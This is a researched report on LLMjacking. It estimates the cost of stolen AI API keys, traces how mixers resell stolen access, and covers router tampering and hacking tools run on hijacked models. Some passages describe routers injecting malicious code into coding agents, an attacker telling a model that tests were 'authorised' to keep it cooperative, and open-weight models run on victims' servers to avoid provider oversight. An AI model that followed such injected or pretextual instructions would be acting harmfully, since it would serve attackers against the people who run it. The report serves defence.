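Once an intruder's requests reach a model, the bill depends on how many requests there are, how long they and their answers are, and what the model costs:

Bill = number of requests × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The token counts are averages per request and the prices are per token. If the intruder uses several models, each needs its own calculation. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. Providers generally charge the output price for the reasoning that some models write before answering, so a short reply can still be expensive.

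Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek*, from early 2025, shows how much the choice of model affects the bill. Sysdig counted more than 2 billion tokens passing through illicit proxies that ran on stolen keys. It priced them at the average of each model's input and output prices, for a total of $49,595.83 over four and a half days. Claude 3 Opus accounted for less than half of the tokens (866 million) but nearly four-fifths of the cost, because it was priced at $45 per million tokens while the other models averaged less than $10.

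The same price helps explain why Sysdig's worst-case estimate rose so much during 2024. Brucato's estimate of $46,080 a day assumed an average price of $16 per million tokens. With the same quota in the same four regions, Claude 3 Opus would cost $129,600 a day, which is consistent with Sysdig's later figure of over $100,000.

Request length can matter even more. The story about the young wizard cost less than a cent because it involved about 300 tokens. A coding agent may send a large part of a program to the model, then send most of it again with its next question. At $5 per million input tokens, a request with 100,000 tokens of code costs 50 cents before the model writes anything.

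The quota limits how fast these costs can grow. With Brucato's starting quota of 500,000 tokens a minute and an average price of $45 per million, an intruder could run up at most $22.50 a minute in one region, and would need about a month to reach $1 million. A quota a hundred times larger would cut that to less than eight hours. Companies that use AI heavily often need high quotas, so they may be more exposed than a small firm with a new account.

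### Time to detection

At a steady rate of use, the bill is proportional to how long the misuse lasts. METR, an AI safety research organisation, lost control of an API key in March 2026 after a login check on a researcher's application silently failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the attacker used the key for three weeks. Charges averaged about $29,000 a day, far below the worst days in Google's report, but totalled $600,000 over that period.

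The theft was hard to spot because METR's own researchers routinely send huge numbers of requests to models. METR also had no way to cap spending on that kind of key. The usage would have cost a paying customer $600,000, but METR did not lose that amount in cash because the model's developer had supplied the credits for free.

Some victims have several days to act before the large charges begin. Wiz, a cloud-security company owned by Google, traced two company keys stolen through one of the developer platforms that attackers breached in autumn 2026. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), someone tested both keys within 30 minutes of the theft. The first key was then used for 14 to 120 calls a day, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. On the fourth day, traffic jumped to about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The second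 key turned up a week after the theft in what looked like a resale pool, and one address used it to make about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours.

Revoking either key during those quiet days would have prevented nearly all the charges. Other victims have much less time. In cases Unit 42 has handled, thieves connected exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes.

### The Jet Night case

Google's most detailed example involves Jet Night, the $60-a-month reseller. One of the thieves supplying it with keys sent over 500,000 calls in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second, and the victim's token costs came to nearly $1 million. If those calls account for the whole sum, each cost a little under $2 on average.

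That is an expensive call, about 270 times the price of the wizard story. The accounts of the case in Help Net Security and Infor.pl do not name the models or give the length of the requests, so we can only work out what would produce such an average:

| Price per million tokens | An average request costing $2 |
|---|---|
| $8 input, $24 output (Claude 2, early 2024) | 175,000 tokens in, 25,000 out |
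| $5 input, $25 output (assumed) | 300,000 tokens in, 20,000 out |
| $10 input, $50 output (assumed) | 150,000 tokens in, 10,000 out |

The two assumed prices are illustrative and don't come from any particular model. In English, 300,000 tokens is roughly 225,000 words, a little longer than *Moby-Dick*. An agent working through a large body of code could send that much in a single request, but half a million requests would have to average that length. Providers also tend to charge less for text that a customer sends repeatedly, so an agent's requests might have to be even longer.

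The sources don't make clear whether the whole sum built up in those eight hours. Help Net Security puts the calls and the costs in one sentence, which suggests that it did. Infor.pl describes the eight hours of calls, then says separately that Jet Night passed costs of nearly $1 million on to the victim. On that reading, the eight hours may have been only the busiest part of a longer theft.

The $1 million bill seems more likely to have come from a longer theft than from one lasting eight hours. In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Google calls the $1 million cumulative and says only that daily charges were more than $100,000. If one victim had run up nearly $1 million in eight hours, Google could have reported a daily figure almost ten times as high.

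Other evidence also suggests that stolen calls cost a few cents each. Wiz estimated that its two keys ran up more than $100,000 at list prices. About 90% of the calls made with the first key succeeded, as did over a million of those made with the second. Together that is roughly 1.7 million successful calls, at about 6 cents each. At that price, 500,000 calls would cost about $29,000. Unit 42 says that resale services can make tens of millions of calls a day and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, which also implies a few cents per call or less.

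If Jet Night's calls had cost 6 cents each, reaching $1 million would have taken about 17 million calls, or between 11 and 12 days of continuous use at the pace of those eight hours. Jet Night's customers may have used more expensive models than Wiz's thieves did, or sent much longer requests, so the theft could have been shorter.

The case does not support TechRadar's "six digits in six minutes", even if the bill rose as fast as the case could suggest, to nearly $1 million in eight hours. That is about $2,100 a minute, so the bill would have taken about 48 minutes to pass $100,000, eight times as long as TechRadar's figure.

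### Charges compared with estimates

The published figures for LLMjacking losses measure several different things. A bill or a provider's usage record shows what someone consumed. Sysdig's researchers saw the tokens but had to estimate the cost, which they put at $49,596. Since they averaged the input and output prices, the estimate would be too high if most of the tokens were input, as they often are when programs send long documents.

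Brucato's $46,000 a day and Sysdig's later $100,000 a day are worst-case estimates rather than actual bills. TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* presented the first as a possible bill in 2024, but people can easily leave out the conditions when they repeat such estimates. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* cites a rough Sysdig calculation that round-the-clock use of GPT-4 could cost an account holder more than half a million dollars. The article gives no time period, so we cannot compare that figure with other estimates.

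Request counts can also change when other outlets report them. CyberInsider attributes 85,000 requests to 11 July 2024 alone, but Sysdig counted them over several months.

Some large reported losses are totals across many victims. In October 2026, attackers broke into Railway, a platform that hosts other companies' applications, and took AI keys that its customers had stored there. Railway estimated the unauthorised usage at US$740,000, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. The attackers had decrypted the stored settings of up to 100,000 customer workspaces. An even split would be about $7 per workspace, but the attackers picked out AI keys and favoured customers with many stored settings, so a small share of customers probably bore most of the cost.

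Some losses are modest. After attackers stole keys from the coding tool OpenCode on 16 October 2026, users reported charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). Infobae notes that these reports are individual testimony and that nobody has independently verified the losses. A small business can also lose far more. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that the $82,314 Gemini bill went to a team of three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month.

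| Case | Amount | Period | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet Night's victim (Help Net Security) | Nearly $1 million | At least several hours, perhaps days | Token costs at one organisation |
| Railway's customers (iTnews) | About $740,000 | Not stated | Estimated usage across many victims |
| METR (Infosecurity Magazine) | About $600,000 | Three weeks | Commercial value of free credits |
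| Two companies traced by Wiz (Infobae) | More than $100,000 together | 30 hours and 13 hours of heavy use | Usage at list prices |
| Mexican developers (Maruccia) | $82,314 | About two days | Charges on one bill |
| Illicit proxies (Sysdig) | $49,596 | Four and a half days | Observed tokens at average prices |
| OpenCode users (Global Security Mag) | Hundreds to over $1,000 each | Not stated | Charges that users reported |

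None of these amounts is necessarily what the victim finally paid, since some providers refund part or all of a fraudulent bill.

### Other losses near $1 million

Two other companies described losses of nearly $1 million before Google published its report. In an analysis online by August 2026, Unit 42 wrote that stolen credentials had led to nearly a million dollars in charges in cases it had handled. The wording leaves unclear whether that total came from one victim or several. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, an article for Okta on 9 September, Kirk (2026) mentioned an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before the fraud was "discovered and contained".

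Kirk names neither the organisation nor a source, and Kirk's wording closely resembles Unit 42's "discovery and containment". Okta's technical study of stolen session tokens lists the same loss alongside a $25,000 bill for a software architect and $600,000 in credits taken from an AI testing organisation. The last case is almost certainly the one METR disclosed on 31 August. Okta therefore seems to have collected published examples, and its $1 million case is probably Unit 42's.

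Unit 42's case could be the same incident as one of Google's. Both companies investigate break-ins for paying clients, neither names the victim, and a large company may hire more than one firm after an expensive incident. The similar sums are only weak evidence of a match, because any bill just under $1 million is likely to be reported as "nearly $1 million". Unit 42 may well have handled a separate incident, but we cannot count it as one without more details.

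Google said charges reached $1 million at "some organizations," which implies at least two victims, though all of the evidence for a second victim may come from the same investigators.

### How typical the large bills are

The press accounts of Google's report mention "several" incidents but do not give the number of victims, the median loss or the total, so we cannot say what a typical victim loses or how likely a company is to become one.

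The way resellers operate suggests that many losses are much smaller. According to Dark Reading, people who run illicit proxies do not necessarily want big bills, because a sudden jump is likely to alert the account's owner. They may spread their customers' requests over dozens or hundreds of stolen credentials. One proxy that Sysdig recorded had 55 keys for DeepSeek alone. If its operators had spread the $49,596 of usage evenly over 55 accounts, each owner would have paid about $900 for the four and a half days. A company that already spends tens of thousands of dollars a month on AI might never notice an extra $900.

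The case of Jet Night's victim shows that not every thief is so careful. A reseller with few working keys may have to send a lot of traffic through each one, and a thief who expects the owner to revoke a key soon has little reason to use it slowly. Published cases are therefore likely to overrepresent thefts large enough to notice, while slower ones go unnoticed in ordinary invoices. This bias makes the average loss look larger than it is and probably makes the crime look rarer.

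### Evidence of growth

Collier's remark that GTIG saw only a handful of incidents early in 2026 describes what one team noticed. Its caseload could rise because LLMjacking is more common, because more victims ask for help, or because analysts have learned to recognise it. Hultquist also spoke of a significant increase this year, according to LB.ua, and Unit 42 says it has responded to a growing number of cases, but neither gave a figure. LLMjacking is very probably increasing, since two competing firms see the same trend in their own work, but these statements don't show how fast.

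CrowdStrike offers percentages, but Shivam's account of its 2026 report shows that none of them measures the growth of LLMjacking:

- **An 89% rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI.** This covers 2025 and includes attackers who use AI for tasks such as phishing. They may have paid for that AI themselves.
- **The 171% rise in financially motivated cloud attacks.** This total also includes cryptomining and credential theft, so it could have risen this much even if LLMjacking had stayed flat.
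- **A 16% share for "AI Model Access".** This is a share of the techniques CrowdStrike observed from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the research organisation MITRE. The category is about gaining access to a model, which can be a step towards many kinds of attack.
- **An 8% share for "Impact" techniques.** Cost Harvesting, the deliberate inflation of a victim's bill, was the most common of these, so it made up no more than 8% of the techniques observed.

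The last two figures are shares for a single year, with no earlier share for comparison. They are also based on counts of techniques, and one break-in can involve several, so the 16% does not mean one in six attacks on AI systems was LLMjacking.

Decoy servers provide a better count of attempts. Techzine reports that the security company Pillar Security set up fake AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. This confirms that people were searching systematically for exposed AI systems. But a single attacker can open thousands of sessions, and nobody loses money when an attacker breaks into a decoy.

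Amazon's evidence from the autumn relates more directly to theft. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that began on 3 October and used AI agents to search exposed applications for API keys, check that the keys worked and add them to a shared pool. Amazon disrupted it on 5 November. The agents' records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that the attackers had not necessarily breached all of them. Cybernews gives no figure for the resulting bills.

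Wiz's list of breached developer platforms grew quickly over the same weeks, from nine entries on 30 October to 14 soon after, and then to 15 by iTnews' count. One such platform can hold the keys of thousands of companies, so potential victims far outnumber the platforms listed. Wiz found no flaw common to all the breaches and too little evidence to attribute them to one group. A few active groups could be behind all of them, and a single month is too short to tell whether breaches will continue at this pace.

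## How stolen access is pooled and resold

Google uses the term "LLM mixer" for an illicit gateway that pools stolen AI access and resells it. Customers can buy a subscription and may never see a stolen key.

To the buyer, this looks much like any other software subscription. In August 2026 Okta examined Poison Claude, a reseller of discounted access to Anthropic's models. According to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026), customers pay in cryptocurrency and receive an API key that Poison Claude itself issues. They then change a few settings so that their coding assistant sends its requests to Poison Claude instead of Anthropic. The operators say their discount comes from free credits, so Poison Claude may not be a mixer in Google's sense, but a mixer handles requests in much the same way:

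1. The subscriber's program sends a prompt to the mixer, along with the key that the mixer issued.
2. The mixer checks the subscription, records the use and picks a stolen key from its pool.
3. It forwards the prompt to the model's provider with the stolen key. The provider recognises a valid account, runs the model and returns the answer.
4. The mixer passes the answer to the subscriber.
5. The provider adds the tokens to the victim's bill.

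According to Clubic, the criminals keep the subscription fee and the victim company pays for the usage. The company's bill grows with every token used, even though the monthly fee stays the same.

Unit 42 found that many resellers run on one of a few open-source programs, such as one-api and new-api, which rotate the real credentials, handle customers' billing and route each request to a model. Willison (2026) points out that both programs are legitimate. A company with several API keys can use one to spread its traffic across them, so finding the program on a server does not prove that the keys are stolen.

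### Why operators pool keys

A subscription service built on a single stolen key can serve only as many customers at once as the key's quota allows, and the key's owner may revoke it at any moment. With a pool, the gateway can switch to another key when one reaches its quota or stops working. Subscribers may not notice, because the key they hold belongs to the mixer and still works. A pool can also cover models from several developers, and it makes each victim's bill less conspicuous.

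TechRadar reports that the operators Google investigated also metered their customers' use and hid where the requests came from. They need their own meter because the provider counts tokens only for the victim's account and cannot tell one subscriber from another. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes some packages with a set number of tokens and others with a set number of requests of any length. A seller who paid for tokens could lose a lot of money on the second type, since one request can contain a large part of a program, but long requests cost a seller with stolen keys nothing. Even an operator who sells unlimited plans has a reason to track use, since it can help catch subscribers who share their keys.

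Operators and account sellers both need replacements for blocked accounts. According to LB.ua, AI companies look for signs of abuse, so some sellers offer "guaranteed access", promising free new credentials if the provider blocks the original account. Such guarantees only make sense if sellers can replace lost accounts cheaply. Gizmodo's *There’s a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* describes Telegram shops with round-the-clock customer support, money-back guarantees and bulk discounts.

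### Intruders and resellers

Google found that one group of criminals often breaks into companies while another runs the mixer. In one investigation, it observed two groups working together this way. The split is practical because breaking into a cloud account takes different skills from running a subscription business with payments, customer complaints and a Telegram channel. Intruders can sell to several resellers, who can also buy from other intruders.

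Intruders can also sell access through middlemen. Unit 42 says that access brokers, who trade in access to other people's systems, readily offer privileged corporate developer accounts on dark web marketplaces. At the Warsaw briefing, Collier said that nobody on criminal forums would pay much for a private AI account, but that people do pay for corporate ones (Infor.pl). Private plans cap usage, which leaves much less to resell.

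After a victim revokes a stolen key, the reseller can buy another elsewhere, and the intruder who sold the revoked key may still have access to the victim's cloud.

In another case, an attacker registered a domain resembling the name of one of the victim's internal machines and used it to channel the company's AI access into a resale operation called newapi.pro. Help Net Security reports that paying customers used up the victim's quotas. The similar name could help such traffic pass as the company's own if someone checked the logs in a hurry. The operation's name resembles that of the open-source program new-api, but that does not implicate the program's developers.

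Some intruders run the gateway themselves. TechRadar describes one who set up publicly accessible proxies offering several leading models under the name D1337-KAIROS. TechRadar does not mention paying customers, so this may not have been a resale business.

### Jet Night's prices and income

Jet Night's unlimited plan cost about $60 a month and supposedly included the most advanced models. According to Help Net Security, a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250, so a subscriber would save 40% to 76%.

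Jet Night would have needed about 16,700 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to bring in $1 million. It may well have had far fewer. A configuration error revealed that Poison Claude had 881 users, and The Hacker News puts a similar service at nearly 970. With 1,000 subscribers, Jet Night would have taken in $60,000 a month, so the nearly $1 million charged to one victim would equal more than a year of its income.

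The victim can lose far more than the criminals earn because the operator does not pay for the tokens. An ordinary reseller would lose money on a subscriber who paid $60 and used $1,000 worth of tokens, and would soon impose a limit. An operator with stolen keys can let that subscriber continue until a key stops working. Subscribers also use more than they would at full price, so the bill overstates what the criminals could have earned from the same tokens. Poison Claude charges 5% to 15% of the official price per token, depending on the model, so $1 million of use would bring in $50,000 to $150,000. A mixer's operator may also have to share the income with whoever supplied the keys.

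Jet Night announced several outages on its Telegram channel. Google thinks they probably happened because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys, though ordinary technical trouble could explain some of them. If Google is right, Jet Night's pool was probably small, since losing one victim's keys should not bring down a service that has keys from hundreds of others. A small pool would also fit the size of that victim's bill.

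### Cheap access without stolen keys

Google argues that, given the price gap, Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys. The gap alone does not prove this, because resellers have several other ways to get cheap tokens.

Poison Claude says on its website that it adds accounts with free credits to its pool, and its advertisements mention a $100 bonus for accounts on Amazon Bedrock. If that is true, the service can undercut the official price by 85% or more without breaking into any company. ITPro reports that resellers also exploit the credits that AI developers give to startups.

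Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard that found many more sources of resold access. Some fraudsters open accounts that bill later, perhaps with a stolen card, and make sure no valid payment method remains when the bill arrives. Others pay a small amount in advance, use as much as they can and then ask the card company to reverse the payment. Resellers also reverse-engineer consumer apps that have AI features, or route their customers' requests through a poorly built support chatbot. Each account may yield little before someone shuts it down, but fraudsters can automate the process and repeat it thousands of times.

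*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists several kinds of suppliers that support this trade: account farms that open accounts in bulk, services that provide phone numbers for sign-up checks, and brokers who create false identities. Some of the methods it describes may be technically legal, such as reselling unused quotas or splitting one subscription among several people. Five people sharing a $250 plan would pay $50 each, less than Jet Night charged. But they would also share its usage cap, so a reseller could not honestly call the plan unlimited.

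The volume of use is better evidence of stolen access than the price is. Getting $1 million of model use from $100 credits would take 10,000 accounts, and each would have to pass the provider's sign-up checks. A single company with high quotas could supply as much in days. There is also direct evidence about Jet Night, because Google linked the service to an attacker who was providing it with stolen API keys. That evidence doesn't depend on whether the service could profit at $60 a month without stolen access.

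Who loses money also depends on where the tokens come from. When they come from free credits or accounts whose bills go unpaid, the AI provider or cloud platform bears the loss first, and no corporate customer receives an unexpected invoice.

### How the market developed

In 2024, some criminals used stolen access to run finished products. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes an experiment by the security company Permiso. Permiso had investigated several hijacked Amazon accounts but could not see what the attackers were asking the models, because none of the account owners had switched on full logging of prompts and answers. It therefore leaked its own key on GitHub with logging enabled. Within minutes, an online sex-chat service was using the key, and it made more than 75,000 successful calls over two days. The service's paying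 subscribers may not have known whose account the chatbot ran on.

Other attackers sold the access itself. Sysdig reported in September 2024 that the buyers included entities in sanctioned countries and people whom AI providers had banned. By early 2025, the company was watching shared proxies that pooled dozens of stolen keys.

Pillar Security used decoy servers in December 2025 and January 2026 to uncover a better organised campaign, which it named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Techzine describes three linked participants: one scanned the internet for exposed AI servers, another tested whether they worked, and a marketplace sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% off. Attempts to exploit a server began within hours of it appearing in public scan results. The marketplace sold through Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. The 35,000 attack sessions that Pillar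 recorded may not all have been part of this operation. By the end of January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect AI models to other software.

By September 2026, Google had found discounts of up to 97% on access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some of the lowest prices may have legitimate explanations. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) cites a reseller that charged $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM, compared with $1.12 from the official service. GLM is an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines, so a seller does not need a key from its developer.

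| Offer | Reported | Discount from the official price |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Bizarre Bazaar's marketplace (Techzine) | Early 2026 | 40–60% |
| Poison Claude (The Hacker News) | August 2026 | 85–95% per token |
| Underground offers in general (Kirk) | September 2026 | Sometimes 70–90% on subscriptions |
| Access to leading models (LB.ua) | September 2026 | Up to 97% |
| GLM from one reseller (Help Net Security) | October 2026 | About 95% on input tokens |
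| Jet Night (Help Net Security) | November 2026 | 40–76% on a subscription |

These figures do not show that discounts grew during 2026, because they come from different sellers with different products, and "up to 97%" is the largest discount offered. Jet Night's discount, reported last, was one of the smallest.

Average account prices on underground forums more than doubled in 2026, but accounts can still sell at steep discounts. At 97% off, access to a $200 plan costs $6, even if that is double a January price of $3. ITmedia reports that the numbers of buyers and sellers both rose dramatically, with demand concentrated on commercial models such as Claude and Gemini and on coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. Rising prices despite more sellers suggest that demand is growing faster than supply, although the mix of accounts on sale may also have shifted towards expensive ones.

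### Transfer stations

Unit 42 calls the grey-market resellers between official AI providers and their users "transfer stations". Many advertise in Chinese on marketplaces such as Taobao and sell their own credits, which customers can buy anonymously. One advertisement offered access to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for ¥32.9, or less than $5.

Google uses "LLM mixer" for services that pool stolen access, while a transfer station may get its access in any of the ways Lenhard found. Unit 42 argues that many transfer stations turn to stolen credentials because nobody can profit by buying tokens at full price and selling them at a discount. It has traced malicious requests on victims' accounts to domains running new-api. But operators can also get tokens cheaply through free credits and payment fraud, so the share of operators that depend on stolen corporate keys is uncertain.

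Transfer stations offer access as well as low prices. Leading American AI companies restrict access from China, and China's own internet controls block some of their services, so a developer there may need an intermediary to use these models at all. The AI company receives requests only from the transfer station, so it cannot easily tell who the users are or which country they are in.

The security company Team Cymru found more than 80,000 of these relays serving users in China, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026). Of the first 10,867 it confirmed, 9,456 ran sub2api, an open-source program that can turn a flat-rate subscription into API access. Of the 26 commercial sponsors listed on the project's public page, 15 sell access through relays, seven sell connections that make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes, and two sell AI accounts.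 Team Cymru says the account sellers obtain the accounts by exploiting promotional offers and possibly through theft.

The 80,000 relays are servers, and many could belong to the same business or to a few friends who share an account. In one cluster in the United States, Team Cymru saw just over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connect to 304 relays, or about 13 addresses per relay. Several people can share one address, but the average suggests that many relays are small.

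### What buyers risk

The most obvious risk for buyers is losing access. A provider can shut down the account or a victim can revoke the key, and a buyer who paid in cryptocurrency has little hope of a refund if the seller disappears. Okta and Unit 42 also warn that a reseller can secretly send requests to a cheaper, weaker model than the one the buyer paid for.

The reseller can also read everything that passes through its gateway, because it has to receive prompts in readable form to forward them. Developers' prompts often contain private code or passwords. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes a study of 28 paid and 400 free routers, services that pass requests on to AI models. The researchers sent decoy Amazon credentials through the routers, and 17 of the free ones tried to use them. One router also emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose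 private key the researchers had planted.

A router can also change the model's answers. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into a model's instructions to a coding agent, which may then run the code on the buyer's computer. In one case, the changes began only after 50 normal requests, so a short test would have missed them.

Resellers may also take access from one another. The researchers set up poorly protected relays of their own, and outsiders used them in working resale routes, sending about 2 billion tokens through them and exposing 99 credentials. A buyer's prompt can therefore pass through several strangers' servers, although the buyer knows only the first. Credentials stolen from those prompts could then give another reseller access to sell.

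### HD Moore's test of commercial AI services

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, ran a much larger test from July to November 2026. He tested commercial AI providers and routing services, which openly sell access to models and have legitimate customers, but did not test LLM mixers. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* names OpenRouter and Vercel as examples of routing services, which can forward a request to the cheapest provider of a given model.

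Moore put nearly two million unique decoys into otherwise normal prompts. The decoys included fake passwords, Amazon cloud keys, web addresses and links to private code. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, each decoy went to one provider in a single request, so if someone later used it, Moore could tell which request had leaked. To find out whether a reseller or the company running the model was responsible, Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and compared the results.

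Far more than three decoys leaked, according to fuller accounts than the one in Root.cz, which reports misuse in three cases. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes three types of problem, not three cases. The most serious was evidence of break-ins at companies that host AI models, with data exposed from at least three providers. In the largest case, attackers stole a couple of hundred of the Amazon keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. They also tried to switch on Amazon's AI models and add their own users to the decoy accounts, as intruders do in LLMjacking.

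Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore concluded that someone was copying the data as requests entered the provider's systems. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

Resellers on a marketplace for AI computing could also read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools, without breaking into anything.

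Third, some providers appeared to ignore their own privacy settings. Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory visited secret web addresses contained in more than half of the requests that Moore sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or "Zero Data Retention", a setting meant to prevent storage. Visiting a link is less harmful than using a stolen key, but it shows that something had read the prompt.

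The theft of a few hundred keys out of two million decoys is a poor estimate of a customer's risk, because many decoys were not keys and the leaks were concentrated at certain providers. Mixers could be worse, since their operators are already criminals with no lawful business to protect, but Moore's results cannot be used to estimate how much worse.

OpenRouter removed three providers in response, which it has not publicly named. It says the breach did not involve its own systems, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. It also notified customers who might be affected, which a mixer is unlikely to do for its subscribers. It withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, until they pass new checks.

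## What else hijacked AI access is used for

Some intruders keep hijacked AI access for their own use. In 2024, Sysdig saw an attacker ask a model to write a script for further abuse of Amazon Bedrock. By 2026, investigators had found intruders building whole AI systems on a victim's account and running hacking tools on other people's models.

### An AI system in a victim's cloud

The intrusion Google described in September 2026, which began with an exposed GitHub credential, is the most complete example. According to ITmedia, the attacker switched on Google's enterprise AI service, then set up the AI gateway LiteLLM, software for an AI agent called Manus, and several large virtual machines with 48 processors each. The attacker made the gateway and the agent reachable from outside the company. They also applied to raise the account's limit on Nvidia graphics processors, the chips that run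 most AI models. A hardware limit normally caps the cost of this kind of theft, and raising it would allow a larger bill.

The attacker then fed the victim's data to the system through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a set of documents and gives the most relevant passages to a model along with each question. Companies use it to let staff ask questions about company files. It could also help an intruder find valuable documents without reading thousands of others, though ITmedia does not say what this attacker was looking for.

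The victim paid for all of it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) dates what is evidently the same break-in to April. Neither account gives the size of the bill or says whether outsiders used the public service. The attacker may have meant to sell access to the service.

### Data theft alongside LLMjacking

The same attacker searched the company's databases for API keys and other credentials. According to Help Net Security, the data-warehouse intruder in Google's November report did much the same.

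Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026) compares the threat from hijacked AI accounts to the early days of companies' move to the cloud, when hackers hijacked their accounts to reach sensitive files. Business Standard points out that an LLMjacker may have little interest in a company's data.

ITmedia also warns that an attacker with unauthorised access to a company's own model could copy it by model extraction, which means collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them. None of Google's published LLMjacking cases includes this, but attackers have stolen models more directly. SiliconANGLE reports that Mandiant handled several extortion cases of this kind in a single quarter. The stolen material included private models, prompts and source code, and the victims worked in healthcare, media and technology. One group stole drug research and a model from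 a healthcare company and threatened to publish both. SiliconANGLE does not say whether the thieves also ran up AI charges.

### UNC6508 and models without a provider

Google suspects that UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, installed AI models in cloud environments it had already broken into. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that the group targets academic, medical and military research organisations in North America, and that some of its intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year. iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* dates the earliest known activity in the campaign to September 2023 and notes that Beijing regularly denies carrying out or condoning illicit hacking.

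According to LB.ua, Hultquist told the Financial Times that one case of models installed on hacked servers was the work of a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. This is probably the same activity, not a second example.

The models were open-weight, so the group could run them without sending anything to their developers. This avoids several safeguards that come with a commercial provider, which can look for signs of abuse in customers' requests and close their accounts. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* notes that a payment method also leaves a trail for investigators. SiliconANGLE reports that another alleged China-linked group used Gemini to design an automated hacking system, and that Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved while the group was still trying to build it. When an open-weight model runs on a victim's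 server, no provider sees the prompts or has an account to close. The attacker can also choose a version with the trained refusals removed.

The provider still monitors requests made with stolen access to a commercial model, but those requests appear under the victim's name. Kirk warns that this makes it much harder to trace an attack to its real source.

An espionage group could avoid a provider's oversight just as well by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but the victim's servers give it free hardware and a better hiding place. Ticong observes that research institutions already use a lot of computing power, so an extra AI workload may not stand out. The group could also analyse stolen documents without moving them out of the network, though the accounts do not cover what it used the models for.

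### Hacking tools that run on other people's models

On 12 June 2026, Sysdig's researchers saw someone use an exposed model server to power an automated hacking tool. Clark (2026) explains in *LLMjacking evolved* that the attacker needed no stolen credential. The server ran Ollama, a widely used program for running models on one's own machines, which by default accepts requests from anyone who can reach it. Researchers have counted about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries.

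The tool divided an attack into stages, such as identifying a target's software, matching it to known flaws, writing code to exploit them and searching captured files for passwords. The model made the decisions at each stage, and ordinary software carried them out. In one version, the model could only propose an attack, and a separate program checked whether it had worked, so the model could not mislead the operator with a false report of success. Sysdig learned the tool's design because the tool sent its full instructions with every request.

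The attack tool's developer kept adding stages and rewriting instructions during a session of about eight and a half hours, then returned two days later with the additions in place. Every target was on a private network, and the case documents no attack on a real victim. The targets included two invented practice applications and, apparently, the training labs of HackTheBox, where people learn hacking legally. The developer told the model that the tests were authorised, which Clark interprets as a way to keep it cooperative. Clark allows that the tool might have a legitimate purpose, though taking someone else's computing power to develop it was still illegal.

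Zenity's *Bring Your Own Agent* describes an attempted attack on a real target through a hijacked model server. The attacker kept sending retry commands until the security company's sensors blocked the attack. The retries suggest that a person was directing it. In a separate incident on 19 March 2026, someone connected an exposed model server to HexStrike AI, which lets an AI agent operate more than 150 hacking tools.

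TechRadar reports that the attacker behind D1337-KAIROS, the publicly accessible proxies in Google's November report, also installed a backdoor that sent instructions to an LLM, which turned them into commands for the backdoor to run on the compromised machine. The operator of an ordinary backdoor has to supply the exact commands, but this design would allow more general instructions. TechRadar does not say what the attacker achieved with it or whose account paid for the model.

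### Hultquist's argument about cheap attacks

Hultquist thinks attackers want AI because it lets them operate at a scale defenders can't handle. In a statement carried by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *Google 威脅情報小組警示：LLM 劫持正興起*, he said they pursue this scale by using agents and by stealing from unwitting third parties. If so, securing AI access would protect other people as well as the company's budget, because it would deny attackers the means to launch many cheap, autonomous attacks. LB.ua adds that criminals with cheap access have a financial advantage over victims, who must pay for the same tools to defend themselves.

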